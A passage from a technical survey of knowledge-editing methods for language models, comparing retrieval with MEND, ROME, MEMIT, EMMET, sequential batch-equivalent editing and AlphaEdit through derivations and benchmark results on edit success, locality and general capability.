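The stronger objection to editing is that the weights don't need to change. In the WikiBigEdit study, Thede and colleagues stored every update in an external memory and added the two most similar entries to the prompt. This method beat all the editors by a wide margin. It was almost perfect on the updates themselves, and its accuracy was 78.64 per cent on rewordings and 66.16 per cent on questions written in a character's voice. Even with the full memory, answering took at most twice as long.

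The comparison somewhat overstates how well retrieval works, since the memory contained the test questions and their answers. In MedKIT, where a system had to find the relevant medical evidence, the best simple retrieval method raised accuracy on the updates by only 11 points. It had the right document among its first three results about 40 per cent of the time. When the experimenters supplied the correct evidence, scores rose by 20 to 50 points, so failed searches explain much of the weakness. *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay* (2026) also criticises retrieval because prompts have limited length and because it adds delay and complexity.

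Retrieval also helped little with two-step questions in WikiBigEdit. The question about the podcast does not mention the iPod, so a search based on its wording may miss the second fact. The system found both facts in only 10 per cent of cases, and even then the models seldom combined them. This gives little reason to prefer editing, because no method in MedKIT, including the editors, produced a meaningful gain on questions that required reasoning with the new facts.

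Retrieval therefore looks like the better choice when the extra time is acceptable and the search works well. Otherwise, editing still has to compete with LoRA combined with averaging, which beat the specialised editors in WikiBigEdit without slowing the model down. But that method also changes the model's behaviour through training, and similar fine-tuning methods in MedKIT damaged some neighbouring facts and general capability, so they too have to balance changing the chosen facts against preserving other behaviour.

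Many systems will combine an edited model with retrieval, and the two can interfere. Anand gave edited and unedited versions of Qwen the same sets of documents, each containing a correct, an outdated and a deliberately misleading one. The unedited model answered 59.2 per cent of the questions correctly. After 1,000 edits to other facts, accuracy fell to 47.1 per cent with the cautious LoRA and 45.4 per cent with MEMIT.

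## From MEND to MEMIT: adding an editing loss and a preservation loss

The most direct way to pursue both goals is to minimise a weighted sum of an editing loss and a preservation loss. Early editing methods trained a neural network to minimise this sum. Later methods used losses simple enough that the best weight change can be calculated with a formula.

### The first editors trained on two goals

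Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020), in *Editable Neural Networks*, trained the model itself so that later corrections would be easy and local. An edit consists of a few steps of ordinary gradient descent, which turn the weights $\theta$ into $\hat\theta$. Training minimises

$$L_{\text{base}}(\theta) + c_{\text{edit}}\,L_{\text{edit}}(\hat\theta) + c_{\text{loc}}\,L_{\text{loc}}(\theta, \hat\theta)$$

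where $L_{\text{base}}$ is the loss on the model's normal task, $L_{\text{edit}}$ is zero once the correction works, and $L_{\text{loc}}$ is the KL divergence between the model's outputs before and after the edit. Larger values of $c_{\text{edit}}$ and $c_{\text{loc}}$ favour good edits at the expense of the normal task. An image classifier trained without the two extra terms had an error rate of 6.3 per cent, and an edit changed that rate by 1.77 points on average. With $c_{\text{loc}} = 0.01$ the figures were 6.31 and 0.86, and with $c_{\text{loc}} = 0.1$ they were 7.19 and 0.65. The tenfold increase in weight thus cost more accuracy than it saved.

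In *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, De Cao, Aziz and Titov left the model as it was and trained a second network, with parameters $\phi$, to read a requested change and output new weights $\theta'$. They made preservation a constraint:

$$\min_{\phi} \sum_{\hat x \in N} L(\theta';\, \hat x, a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{x' \in O} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_\theta(\cdot \mid x') \,\|\, P_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x')\big) \le m$$

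Here $N$ holds the edited question and any rewordings, $a$ is the new answer, and $O$ is a sample of other questions. They cut the limit $m$ by a fifth whenever the network was making over 90 per cent of the changes successfully. They objected to a weighted sum because it penalises a departure from the original outputs but does not rule one out. However, they solved the problem with Lagrangian relaxation, which puts the constraint back into the loss with an adjustable multiplier, so the two approaches are more similar than they implied. The choice of what to limit mattered more. On ZsRE, models kept 98.73 per cent of their other answers under the KL limit, but only 46.66 per cent under a limit on the size of the weight change.

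MEND, which Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, went back to a weighted sum. Its networks take the gradient that fine-tuning would use for the new fact and turn it into a more selective update. They learn to do so by minimising

$$L_{\text{MEND}} = c_e L_e + L_{\text{loc}}, \qquad c_e = 0.1$$

where $L_e$ is the negative log-probability of the new answer to a reworded question and $L_{\text{loc}}$ is the KL divergence on an unrelated input. A rise of 1 in the divergence therefore costs as much as a rise of 10 in the editing loss. Researchers still use this recipe: *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (2026) trains MEND with a weight of 1.0 and three unrelated inputs per edit.

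MEND uses the weight between its editing and preservation losses only during training, so changing the balance means training its networks again. To make several edits at once, MEND computes an update for each edit separately and adds the updates together. On ZsRE, its success rate fell from 98 per cent for one edit to 67 per cent for 125 simultaneous edits.

### ROME: the least disturbance that still makes the edit

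ROME and MEMIT need no training on example edits. They work on the keys and values of a feed-forward matrix $W_0$, so both goals become squared errors between vectors. Let $k$ be the key of the subject to edit, $v$ the value that produces the new answer, and $r = v - W_0 k$ the residual, the change that the edit must make to the value. The columns of $K_0$ are the keys to preserve. Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, write ROME's problem as

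$$\min_{\Delta}\;\|(W_0+\Delta)K_0 - W_0K_0\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad (W_0+\Delta)k = v$$

where $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. De Cao and his co-authors had limited the damage and minimised the editing loss. ROME does the reverse, requiring the edit to succeed and minimising the damage.

The solution takes three lines. With $C_0 = K_0K_0^{\top}$, the damage equals $\operatorname{tr}(\Delta C_0 \Delta^{\top})$. Introducing a vector $\mu$ of Lagrange multipliers for the constraint and setting the derivative to zero gives $\Delta C_0 = \mu k^{\top}$, so $\Delta = \mu k^{\top} C_0^{-1}$. The constraint says that $\Delta k = r$, which determines $\mu$:

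$$\Delta = \frac{r\,k^{\top}C_0^{-1}}{k^{\top}C_0^{-1}k}$$

The smallest change that makes the edit, $r k^{\top}/(k^{\top}k)$, has the same form without $C_0^{-1}$. The extra factor makes the update smaller in directions where the preserved keys are large. Suppose the preserved keys are $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, the new key is $(1, 1)$, and the edit should move the new key's value by one unit.

| Update | Share through each direction | Shift in the value of $(3,0)$ | Shift in the value of $(0,1)$ | Total squared damage |
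|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| ROME | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Both updates make the edit in full, but ROME's does about a third as much damage because most of its change acts along the direction in which the preserved key has a small component.

ROME's formula edits one fact at a time. Meng and colleagues meant ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge and did not propose it for large-scale updates.

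### MEMIT: squared errors for old and new facts together

To edit thousands of facts at once, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, replaced the requirement with a second squared error. With $n$ old pairs of keys and values and $u$ new ones, MEMIT's objective is

$$\min_{\hat W}\;\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\hat W k_i - m_i\|^2 \;+\; \sum_{i=n+1}^{n+u}\|\hat W k_i - m_i\|^2\right)$$

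where $m_i$ is the value that belongs to key $k_i$. The first sum preserves old facts and the second installs new ones.

The derivation assumes that pre-training left the original matrix at the best fit for the old pairs. Write $K_0$ and $M_0$ for the old keys and values, and $K_1$ and $M_1$ for the new. The best fit to the old pairs satisfies $W_0K_0K_0^{\top} = M_0K_0^{\top}$, and the best fit to both sets satisfies

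$$(W_0+\Delta)(K_0K_0^{\top} + K_1K_1^{\top}) = M_0K_0^{\top} + M_1K_1^{\top}$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes the unknown old values:

$$\Delta = R\,K_1^{\top}(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}, \qquad R = M_1 - W_0K_1$$

The old keys are unknown too, but the formula needs only $C_0$, the sum of their products $kk^{\top}$. Meng and colleagues estimate the average product from a sample of text and multiply it by a number $\lambda$, typically 15,000:

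$$C_0 = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[kk^{\top}]$$

A sum over $n$ keys is $n$ times their average, so $\lambda$ effectively acts as the number of old keys. A value of 15,000 gives old knowledge the weight of 15,000 average keys, each weighted the same as one new fact. The appropriate value depends on the model. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) uses 15,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for a LLaMA model.

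Later descriptions of MEMIT sometimes omit the preservation term. *CaseEdit* (2025) gives the objective as the error on the new facts plus $\lambda\|\Delta\|^2$, which penalizes the size of the weight change. This matches MEMIT's objective only if the old keys are spread evenly over all directions. In the two-direction example, a size penalty would apply equally to both directions, although a change in the heavily used one does nine times the damage.

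MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, which the single-matrix objective does not cover. It first uses gradient descent to find a new vector for the subject at the last of these layers, one that makes the model give the new answer. In GPT-J, where MEMIT edits six layers, the earliest layer then supplies a sixth of the required change, the next a fifth of what remains, and so on. MEMIT recomputes the keys after changing each layer because the change alters the input to the next.

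The table shows Meng and colleagues' results for 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J. MEMIT made the edits in one batch, and ROME made them one after another. The locality scores are likelihood-based.

| Editor | Edit success | Generality | Locality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 622.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 293.9 |
| MEND | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 | 618.4 |
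| ROME | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 589.6 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 619.9 |

MEND left the model almost unchanged. ROME's three scores near 50 are about what chance would produce, since each test compares the probabilities of two answers. MEMIT installed nearly all the facts and lost about ten points of locality. But for small numbers of edits, ROME generalised better than MEMIT and had slightly lower locality. Meng and colleagues think this is because ROME must reach the new value exactly, while MEMIT is allowed to fall short of it.

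Gupta and colleagues tested this difference with single edits, restricting both editors to one layer so that MEMIT's spreading of edits across layers could not affect the comparison. On GPT-J, the harmonic mean of the three main scores was 92.34 for both. On Llama 2, ROME had higher generality (96.7 against 91.7) and MEMIT had higher locality (82.83 against 80.79). Spreading mattered only for large batches. A single layer was enough for up to 4,096 edits in GPT-J, but only 256 in Llama 2.

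They then extended ROME's exact requirement to batches and called the result EMMET. For a matrix $K$ of new keys with residuals $R$, it uses

$$\Delta = R\,(K^{\top}C_0^{-1}K)^{-1}K^{\top}C_0^{-1}$$

With one edit, this is ROME's formula. EMMET could make batches of up to 10,000 edits and performed much like MEMIT.

### One formula with two weights

*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* puts these editors into one family by giving each squared error its own weight:

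$$\min_{\Delta}\;\lambda_1\|(W_0+\Delta)K - V\|^2 + \lambda_2\|(W_0+\Delta)K_0 - V_0\|^2$$

$V$ holds the new values and $V_0 = W_0K_0$ the old ones. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\lambda_1(\Delta K - R)K^{\top} + \lambda_2\Delta K_0K_0^{\top} = 0$, and therefore

$$\Delta^{*} = \lambda_1 R K^{\top}\big(\lambda_1 KK^{\top} + \lambda_2 K_0K_0^{\top}\big)^{-1}$$

Only the ratio of the two weights matters, because doubling both doesn't change the solution. MEMIT corresponds to $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 15{,}000$, with the average product in place of $K_0K_0^{\top}$.

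**When $\lambda_1$ goes to infinity**, any error on a new fact becomes infinitely expensive, so the penalty turns into ROME's requirement. To see this in the formula, divide by $\lambda_1$, write $\varepsilon = \lambda_2/\lambda_1$ and $C_0 = K_0K_0^{\top}$, and use the identity

$$K^{\top}(KK^{\top} + \varepsilon C_0)^{-1} = (K^{\top}C_0^{-1}K + \varepsilon I)^{-1}K^{\top}C_0^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. (Multiplying out the two inverses confirms it.) As $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, the right-hand side becomes EMMET's formula, or ROME's if there is only one edit.

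The identity also helps to explain why EMMET and MEMIT perform so similarly. Gupta and colleagues add $0.1\,I$ to the matrix $K^{\top}C_0^{-1}K$ because it is often so close to having no inverse that rounding errors become large. By the identity, this gives the two-weight editor with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. So in practice EMMET doesn't enforce its requirement exactly, and for edits to a single layer it differs from MEMIT only in how heavily it weights the old keys.

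**When $\lambda_2$ goes to infinity**, the update may no longer change the value of any preserved key. It can use only directions at right angles to all of them, the null space that preserved keys leave free. Let $P$ be the matrix that removes everything outside those directions from a vector. The solution tends to

$$\Delta = R K^{\top}P\,(PKK^{\top}P)^{\dagger}$$

where $\dagger$ marks the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse when a matrix has none. Replacing it with an ordinary inverse, after adding a small multiple of $I$ for stability, gives AlphaEdit's update.

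Suppose the only preserved key is $(1, 0)$ and the new key is $(0.8, 0.6)$. An update that acts only on the second direction can make the whole edit without changing the output for the preserved key, but it must be $1/0.6 \approx 1.67$ times as large as the smallest update that makes the edit when preservation is ignored. If the new key were almost parallel to the preserved one, say $(0.995, 0.1)$, the update would have to be ten times as large. It would then greatly change the output for any key that has a large second component and is missing from the preservation set.

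This limit requires the preserved keys to leave some direction free, but according to Gupta and colleagues, they don't. A key in GPT-2 XL has 6,400 entries, and editors collect far more than 6,400 independent keys. With every direction in use, $P$ is zero, and an infinite $\lambda_2$ prevents the edit. AlphaEdit avoids this by treating directions that the preserved keys hardly use as free, so it matches the limit only for an approximate set of preserved keys.

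### What a given pair of weights buys

Take a simple case in which the preserved keys are the unit vectors, one along each axis, so that $K_0K_0^{\top} = I$. There is one new key, of length 1, and the edit should move its value by one unit. The formula reduces to

$$\Delta^{*} = s\,r\,k^{\top}, \qquad s = \frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_1+\lambda_2}$$

The new key's value moves by $\Delta^{*}k = s\,r$, so the edit makes a fraction $s$ of the intended change. The squared damage to the preserved keys is $\|\Delta^{*}\|^2 = s^2$.

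| $\lambda_1 : \lambda_2$ | Share of the change achieved | Squared damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 9 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1 : 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 9 : 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 99 : 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

With equal weights, the editor makes half the change and does a quarter of the damage of a complete edit. Each further step does more damage than the last. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.03 to the damage, while going from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17. If half the change already made "Rome" the most likely answer, the other half would add three quarters of the damage without changing the top answer. The objective doesn't account for this because it measures the distance to the target value, not the model's answer.

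Both squared errors are convex functions of $\Delta$, so the Pareto front cannot bend inwards, and some choice of weights in the sum will select any good compromise. Setting a limit on the damage would lead to the same set of solutions. This holds only for squared errors within one matrix. The model's answers depend on those errors in a complicated way, so the front for edit success and locality may still bend inwards.

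The values of related facts still change in proportion to the overlap between their keys and the edited one. At nine to one, with an overlap of 0.8, the Louvre's value would move by 0.72 of the change intended for the Eiffel Tower's. The preservation term counts damage to the Louvre only to the extent that keys like the Louvre's appear in the sample of text, and they would be rare among 100,000 samples. A weighted sum can therefore keep average damage low and still disturb the few facts closest to the edit.

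### Making edits one at a time

The formulas so far install all the new facts at once. If facts arrive one by one, MEMIT can be applied again for each, but every update then protects only the original keys and may overwrite earlier edits. AlphaEdit and several other editors also protect the keys of past edits. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* calls the first approach history-agnostic and the second history-regularised, and derives a third that, after every edit, gives the same weights as installing all the facts so far in a single batch.

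The batch solution depends on two running sums. After $j$ edits they are

$$A_j = \lambda_2K_0K_0^{\top} + \lambda_1\sum_{i=1}^{j}k_ik_i^{\top}, \qquad B_j = \lambda_1\sum_{i=1}^{j}r_ik_i^{\top}$$

and the best weight change is $\Delta_j = B_jA_j^{-1}$. A new edit with key $k$ and residual $r$ adds one term to each sum. Since $B_j = \Delta_jA_j$ and $A_j = A_{j+1} - \lambda_1kk^{\top}$,

$$\Delta_{j+1} = \big(\Delta_jA_j + \lambda_1rk^{\top}\big)A_{j+1}^{-1} = \Delta_j + \lambda_1\,(r - \Delta_jk)\,k^{\top}A_{j+1}^{-1}$$

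The term $\Delta_jk$ is the amount by which earlier edits have moved the new key's value. Subtracting it stops the editor from making the same change twice. If the value needs to move by 1 unit and earlier edits have moved it by 0.3, the new update needs to supply only the remaining 0.7. The editor doesn't have to store past facts, because $A_j$ and $\Delta_j$ contain everything it needs from them. Statisticians and engineers have long used this kind of calculation, which they call recursive least squares.

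The history-regularised rule uses the growing matrix $A_{j+1}$ but leaves out $\Delta_jk$. The history-agnostic rule also leaves out the past keys. The paper bounds how much each rule can increase the size of the weight matrix over $t$ edits. The bounds assume that no key is longer than $C_k$, that no residual is longer than $C_r$, and that the keys are spread over all directions to a degree measured by $\alpha$. The smallest eigenvalue of $K_0K_0^{\top}$, $\lambda_{\min}$, measures how strongly the old keys protect the direction they cover least.

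| Rule | Largest possible growth | One-number example after 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| History-agnostic | $\dfrac{C_r}{2\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}}\,t$ | 5,000 |
| History-regularised | $\dfrac{C_rC_k}{\alpha}(1+\log t)$ | 8.8 |
| Batch-equivalent | $\dfrac{C_rC_k}{\alpha}$ | 1.0 |

The right-hand column shows the result of applying each rule to a "matrix" that is a single number, with every key and residual equal to 1. A history-agnostic editor adds $1/2$ each time because its formula stays the same as edits accumulate. A history-regularised editor adds $1/2$, then $1/3$, then $1/4$, because past keys make the matrix more resistant to change, and its total grows logarithmically. The batch-equivalent total after $t$ edits is $t/(t+1)$, which stays below 1, the total change the edits are meant to make.

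These are worst cases that rest on strong assumptions. Keys can cover every direction only once there are at least as many edits as a key has entries. A key in Llama 3 8B has 14,336 entries and the paper's tests used 10,000 edits, so the experiments never reached the stage that the constant limit describes. Keys and residuals may also grow as the model deteriorates, which raises the limits. The paper uses this to explain why some editors' weights grew explosively just before collapse. The batch-equivalent editor is safer in this respect because it takes all keys and residuals from the original model, but the user has to keep a copy of that model.

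In the tests, weight growth followed the predicted order. History-agnostic editors damaged the models within a few hundred edits, while history-regularised ones worked for thousands. With history-regularised MEMIT, the weights grew sharply at around 6,000 edits, when the editing scores and accuracy on a sentiment test also fell. The batch-equivalent weights were steadier but not constant. In Qwen3-8B, between the 1,000th and the 10,000th CounterFact edit, the size of the first edited matrix rose from 170 to 212, and the sizes of the edited matrices in the next three layers rose by 4 to 7 per cent.

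Corrections applied to the finished update helped much less. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* added four such methods to history-agnostic AlphaEdit, including RECT, which keeps only the largest relative weight changes in an update. These methods delayed AlphaEdit's collapse by at most a few hundred edits.

### Results after 10,000 edits

The table shows the scores of Qwen3-8B after batch-equivalent editing with MEMIT's objective, one fact at a time.

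| Test set | Edits | Edit success | Generality | Locality | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 1,000 | 98.8 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 72.5 |
| CounterFact | 5,000 | 95.7 | 51.6 | 9.9 | 72.5 |
| CounterFact | 10,000 | 91.3 | 49.0 | 8.8 | 70.5 |
| ZsRE | 1,000 | 94.8 | 89.1 | 38.2 | 73.5 |
| ZsRE | 10,000 | 90.9 | 84.5 | 37.2 | 70.5 |

On Llama 3 with CounterFact, the batch-equivalent editor still had an edit success of 96.4 after 6,000 edits, against 64.6 for HSE, which also takes past edits into account. On ZsRE they scored 97.7 and 97.8. Fine-tuning, MEND and PMET had fallen to zero on both test sets. After 10,000 CounterFact edits, some editors that leave the original weights unchanged had higher edit success, but their new facts carried over less well to rewordings. GRACE had an edit success of 100 and a generality of 13.8, and IKE, which puts example edits into the prompt, had 100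 and 51.2, compared with 92.5 and 71.4 for batch-equivalent AlphaEdit.

A locality of 8.8 is less bad than it looks, because the highest possible score is apparently well below 100. The paper describes its measure as unchanged-output locality, on which an unedited model should score 100. But SERAC and GRACE, two editors that leave the original weights alone, each scored only 21.6 on Llama 3, even though none of SERAC's edits took effect in that test. The test evidently marks many of the original model's answers as wrong, perhaps by comparing them with the dataset's. So the locality of 20.8 that batch-equivalent AlphaEdit reached on Llama 3 after 10,000 edits is close to the maximum.

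Between 1,000 and 10,000 CounterFact edits, Qwen3's locality score fell by 22 per cent of its value and its MMLU score by only 3 per cent. General capability can therefore survive a long series of edits while locality declines. On ZsRE, where locality questions are usually unrelated to the edit, locality fell by less than 3 per cent. This difference would be expected if the damage is concentrated among facts whose keys lie near those of the edited facts. An average over ordinary text does little to protect those keys, and MMLU hardly tests them.

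Generality on CounterFact was also low from the start, at 54.4 after 1,000 edits. A better sequential rule can't correct this, because it reproduces the batch solution and any faults in its objective. Neither squared error directly includes reworded prompts. MEMIT averages a subject's key over several random prefixes, which helps with different contexts but doesn't teach the model a new phrasing of the relation.

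Rounding errors can also break the equivalence. The fastest version of the algorithm updates the inverse of $A_j$ after each edit instead of recomputing it. It made 10,000 edits to Llama 3 in about 9 hours, compared with 16 for MEMIT. But the errors build up, and on Qwen3 this version's edit success after 10,000 CounterFact edits was 81.2, ten points below the batch result. A slower version keeps the sums $A_j$ and $B_j$ and computes the weights from the original matrix each time. It matched the batch scores exactly and produced the figures in the table, so the 9-hour time does not apply to the 91.3 per cent result.

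### Where the match with batch editing ends

The proof requires each edit's key and residual to stay fixed. They do if the editor changes one layer, or if it treats several layers as separate problems, as the main experiments did. They change in MEMIT's own multi-layer procedure, because an update to layer 4 alters the vectors that reach layer 5. The sums stored for layer 5 were therefore computed from keys that the model no longer produces.

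*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* tested two ways of applying the rule anyway, again with 10,000 edits to Qwen3-8B. One calculates the target value for each new fact from the original model, and the other calculates it from the model as edited so far.

| Method | CounterFact: success | CounterFact: locality | ZsRE: success | ZsRE: locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer MEMIT in one batch | 92.1 | 8.5 | 91.3 | 36.9 |
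| Sequential, targets from the original model | 89.7 | 9.0 | 88.8 | 37.4 |
| Sequential, targets from the edited model | 93.8 | 8.3 | 98.3 | 37.8 |

The sequential editor installed fewer facts than the batch method when its targets came from the original model, but more when they came from the edited model. In the latter case, it also had higher locality on ZsRE. A method that departs from the batch solution can therefore do better on both goals. The batch solution is optimal only for squared errors with fixed keys and targets, and those errors predict the model's answers less reliably once several layers interact.

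## AlphaEdit: confining edits to directions that stored facts do not use

With a weighted sum, each new fact makes preservation somewhat worse, because the same weight change affects both squared errors. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to avoid this trade-off by changing a matrix only along directions orthogonal to the preserved keys. Such a change, however large, leaves the preserved values as they were, so the objective no longer needs a preservation term. In the two-weight formula, this corresponds to an infinite weight on the old keys.

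### Computing the update

Like MEMIT, AlphaEdit starts from a sample of 100,000 Wikipedia facts. Their keys form the columns of $K_0$, which for Llama 3 8B has 14,336 rows and so more than 1.4 billion entries. To save memory, the editor works with the smaller matrix $K_0K_0^{\top}$. This loses nothing, because any direction $u$ that the smaller matrix sends to zero satisfies

$$\|K_0^{\top}u\|^2 = u^{\top}K_0K_0^{\top}u = 0$$

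and is therefore at right angles to every preserved key.

The editor then splits the smaller matrix into its eigenvectors and eigenvalues:

$$K_0K_0^{\top} = \sum_j \lambda_j\,u_ju_j^{\top}$$

The directions $u_j$ are perpendicular to one another. Each eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ is the sum of the squared components of the preserved keys along $u_j$, so it measures how heavily those keys use the direction and is zero if none of them uses it. Exact zeros are rare, so Fang and colleagues treat a direction as unused if its eigenvalue is below 0.01. *FedAlphaEdit* (Sugawara and Okada, 2026) reports that the released code uses a cut-off of 0.02.

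With the free directions as the columns of $\hat U$, the projection matrix is

$$P = \hat U\hat U^{\top}$$

Multiplying a vector by $P$ keeps its components along the free directions and removes the rest. AlphaEdit multiplies every weight change by $P$. If the null space is exact, then $PK_0 = 0$ and

$$(W+\Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

so the preserved values stay the same.

What remains is to install the new facts. Let $K_1$ and $V_1$ hold their keys and target values, $R = V_1 - WK_1$ the changes those values need, and $K_p$ the keys of earlier edits. AlphaEdit solves

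$$\min_{\Delta}\;\|(W+\Delta P)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \|\Delta P\|^2 + \|\Delta PK_p\|^2$$

The first term installs the new facts, the second keeps the update small, and the third discourages changes to the values that earlier edits installed. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$(\Delta PK_1 - R)K_1^{\top}P + \Delta P + \Delta PK_pK_p^{\top}P = 0$$

and therefore

$$\Delta_{\text{AlphaEdit}} = RK_1^{\top}P\,\big(K_pK_p^{\top}P + K_1K_1^{\top}P + I\big)^{-1}$$

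The identity matrix $I$ comes from the size term. Later experiments often use $10\,I$, which penalises large updates more heavily. $P$ does not depend on the new facts, so the editor needs to compute it only once per layer.

### An example with two keys

Suppose the only preserved key is $(1, 0)$, and an edit must move the value of the new key $(0.6, 0.8)$ by 1. The smallest update that does this is $(0.6, 0.8)$, but it also moves the preserved key's value by 0.6. The only free direction is $(0, 1)$, so $P$ turns the new key into $(0, 0.8)$. Leaving out the size term for now, the update becomes

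$$\frac{(0,\,0.8)}{0.8^2} = (0,\,1.25)$$

The update moves the new key's value by $1.25 \times 0.8 = 1$ and the preserved key's value by 0. This meets both goals exactly, but the update is 25 per cent longer.

The exact update gets longer as the keys become more alike. For two keys of length 1 with overlap $c$, its length is $1/\sqrt{1-c^2}$. The table also shows how far this update moves the value of a third key, $(0.8, 0.6)$, that is not in the preservation set. The last column gives results with the size term restored at a weight of 0.1.

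| Overlap of new and preserved key | Length of exact update | Shift in the missing key's value | Share of the edit made with the size term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 0.9 | 2.29 | 1.38 | 0.66 |
| 0.99 | 7.09 | 4.25 | 0.17 |

The size term prevents very long updates, but at an overlap of 0.99 the editor then makes only 17 per cent of the intended change. When keys are similar, the editor therefore either falls short of the intended change or risks changing facts outside the sample.

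A new key can also have this problem without closely resembling any single preserved key. If the preserved keys are $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0)$, the new key $(0.7, 0.7, 0.14)$ has an overlap of only 0.7 with each, but its free component is only 0.14. With 100,000 preserved keys, this is the more realistic case.

### What the projection guarantees

If the null space is exact, no AlphaEdit update changes the matrix's output for a sampled key. Because the matrix is linear, the same holds for any weighted combination of sampled keys, and it stays true after any number of edits.

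This protection is limited. A fact whose key has a component in the free directions can still change. The guarantee also covers only one matrix and a fixed key, but AlphaEdit edits five layers of Llama 3. If a prompt contains a token whose key the sample does not cover, an edit in an early layer can alter the keys that reach later layers. Previous edits are protected even less, because the objective penalises changes to their values but does not prevent them.

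If the sample included the Eiffel Tower's key, $P$ would map that key to zero, and no permitted update could make the model say "Rome". A sample that covered everything the model knows would therefore block every correction to an existing fact. AlphaEdit can work only because the sample is incomplete or the null space is approximate, and either one weakens the guarantee that other facts are preserved.

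In another respect, the condition is stricter than necessary, because a matrix's output can change without changing the model's answers. CrispEdit, covered in the next section, includes AlphaEdit as a restrictive special case.

### Results after 2,000 edits

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. The locality scores are likelihood-based.

| Model | Editor | Edit success | Generality | Locality | Fluency |
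|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 7.85 | 10.58 | 89.48 | 635.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | MEMIT | 65.65 | 64.65 | 51.56 | 437.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | AlphaEdit | 98.90 | 94.22 | 67.88 | 622.5 |
| GPT-J | None | 16.22 | 18.56 | 83.11 | 621.8 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 98.55 | 95.50 | 63.64 | 546.3 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.75 | 96.38 | 75.48 | 618.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | None | 22.23 | 24.34 | 78.53 | 626.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 94.70 | 85.82 | 60.50 | 477.3 |
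| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 99.50 | 93.95 | 66.39 | 597.9 |

AlphaEdit beat MEMIT on every measure and every model, by the widest margin on Llama 3. But locality still fell by 8 to 22 points, so the projection did not fully protect the neighbouring facts. On ZsRE, whose locality questions are mostly unrelated to the edits, Llama 3's score did not fall (31.89 before, 32.55 after).

With AlphaEdit, Llama 3 kept its original scores on six language tasks, including MMLU, through 3,000 edits. The other editors had brought those scores close to zero by about 2,000 edits. Fang and colleagues also added the projection to three other editors, including MEMIT and RECT. On average, this raised editing scores by 28 per cent and general capability scores by 43 per cent.

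Models edited with AlphaEdit could still write fluently, though not always accurately. One edit changed the location of Lower Assam, a region of India, to Romania. When asked how to get there, GPT-2 XL edited with AlphaEdit wrote about hotels in "Bari, the capital of Romania". After the same edits with MEMIT, it mostly repeated the word "Mediterranean".

### Repeating the experiments and going to 10,000 edits

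*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (June 2026) reran AlphaEdit's released code. After 2,000 edits, its scores for edit success, generality and locality closely matched the originals. On CounterFact, for example, Llama 3 scored 99.25, 93.40 and 68.96. The study also extended the test to 10,000 edits and added a smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B. The table shows edit success on CounterFact.

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
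|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.45 | 48.24 | 47.51 |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.25 | 49.02 | 69.35 |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.50 | 49.22 | 48.48 |
| GPT-J | 99.80 | 48.28 | 97.83 |

Chance on this test is about 50, and all four models were at that level after 5,000 edits.

GPT-J's recovery is hard to explain. Judging by the standard errors, each score averages all the edits made so far. About 2,600 of GPT-J's first 5,000 edits were therefore failing at the halfway point, but only about 220 of all 10,000 were failing at the end. If both scores come from one run, more than 2,300 failed edits began to work without anyone redoing them. The researchers leave open whether the model recovered or the evaluation was faulty. A faulty evaluation seems more likely, particularly because GPT-J's scores on the general tasks never collapsed.

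The final score for Llama 3 is better supported, because *EvoEdit* reports a similar edit success for AlphaEdit, 66.78 after 10,000 edits in batches of 100.

Llama 3 also lost general capability. Its MMLU score (on a scale from 0 to 1) fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 by the 10,000th edit, and its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. The researchers call the damage gradual because AlphaEdit avoided the abrupt collapse seen with older editors, but the model retained little ability on these tests.

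Editing also affected refusals. XSTest mixes dangerous requests, which a model should refuse, with harmless ones that sound dangerous. Llama 3 began with the best score of the four models and held it for about 5,000 edits, but then its score fell sharply to the level of the others. None of the edits concerned safety, so a check limited to the edited facts and their neighbours would have missed the drop.

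Results on other models varied. Qwen2.5 3B reached an edit success of 99.80 after 2,000 edits and lost only four points of locality. Two models failed:

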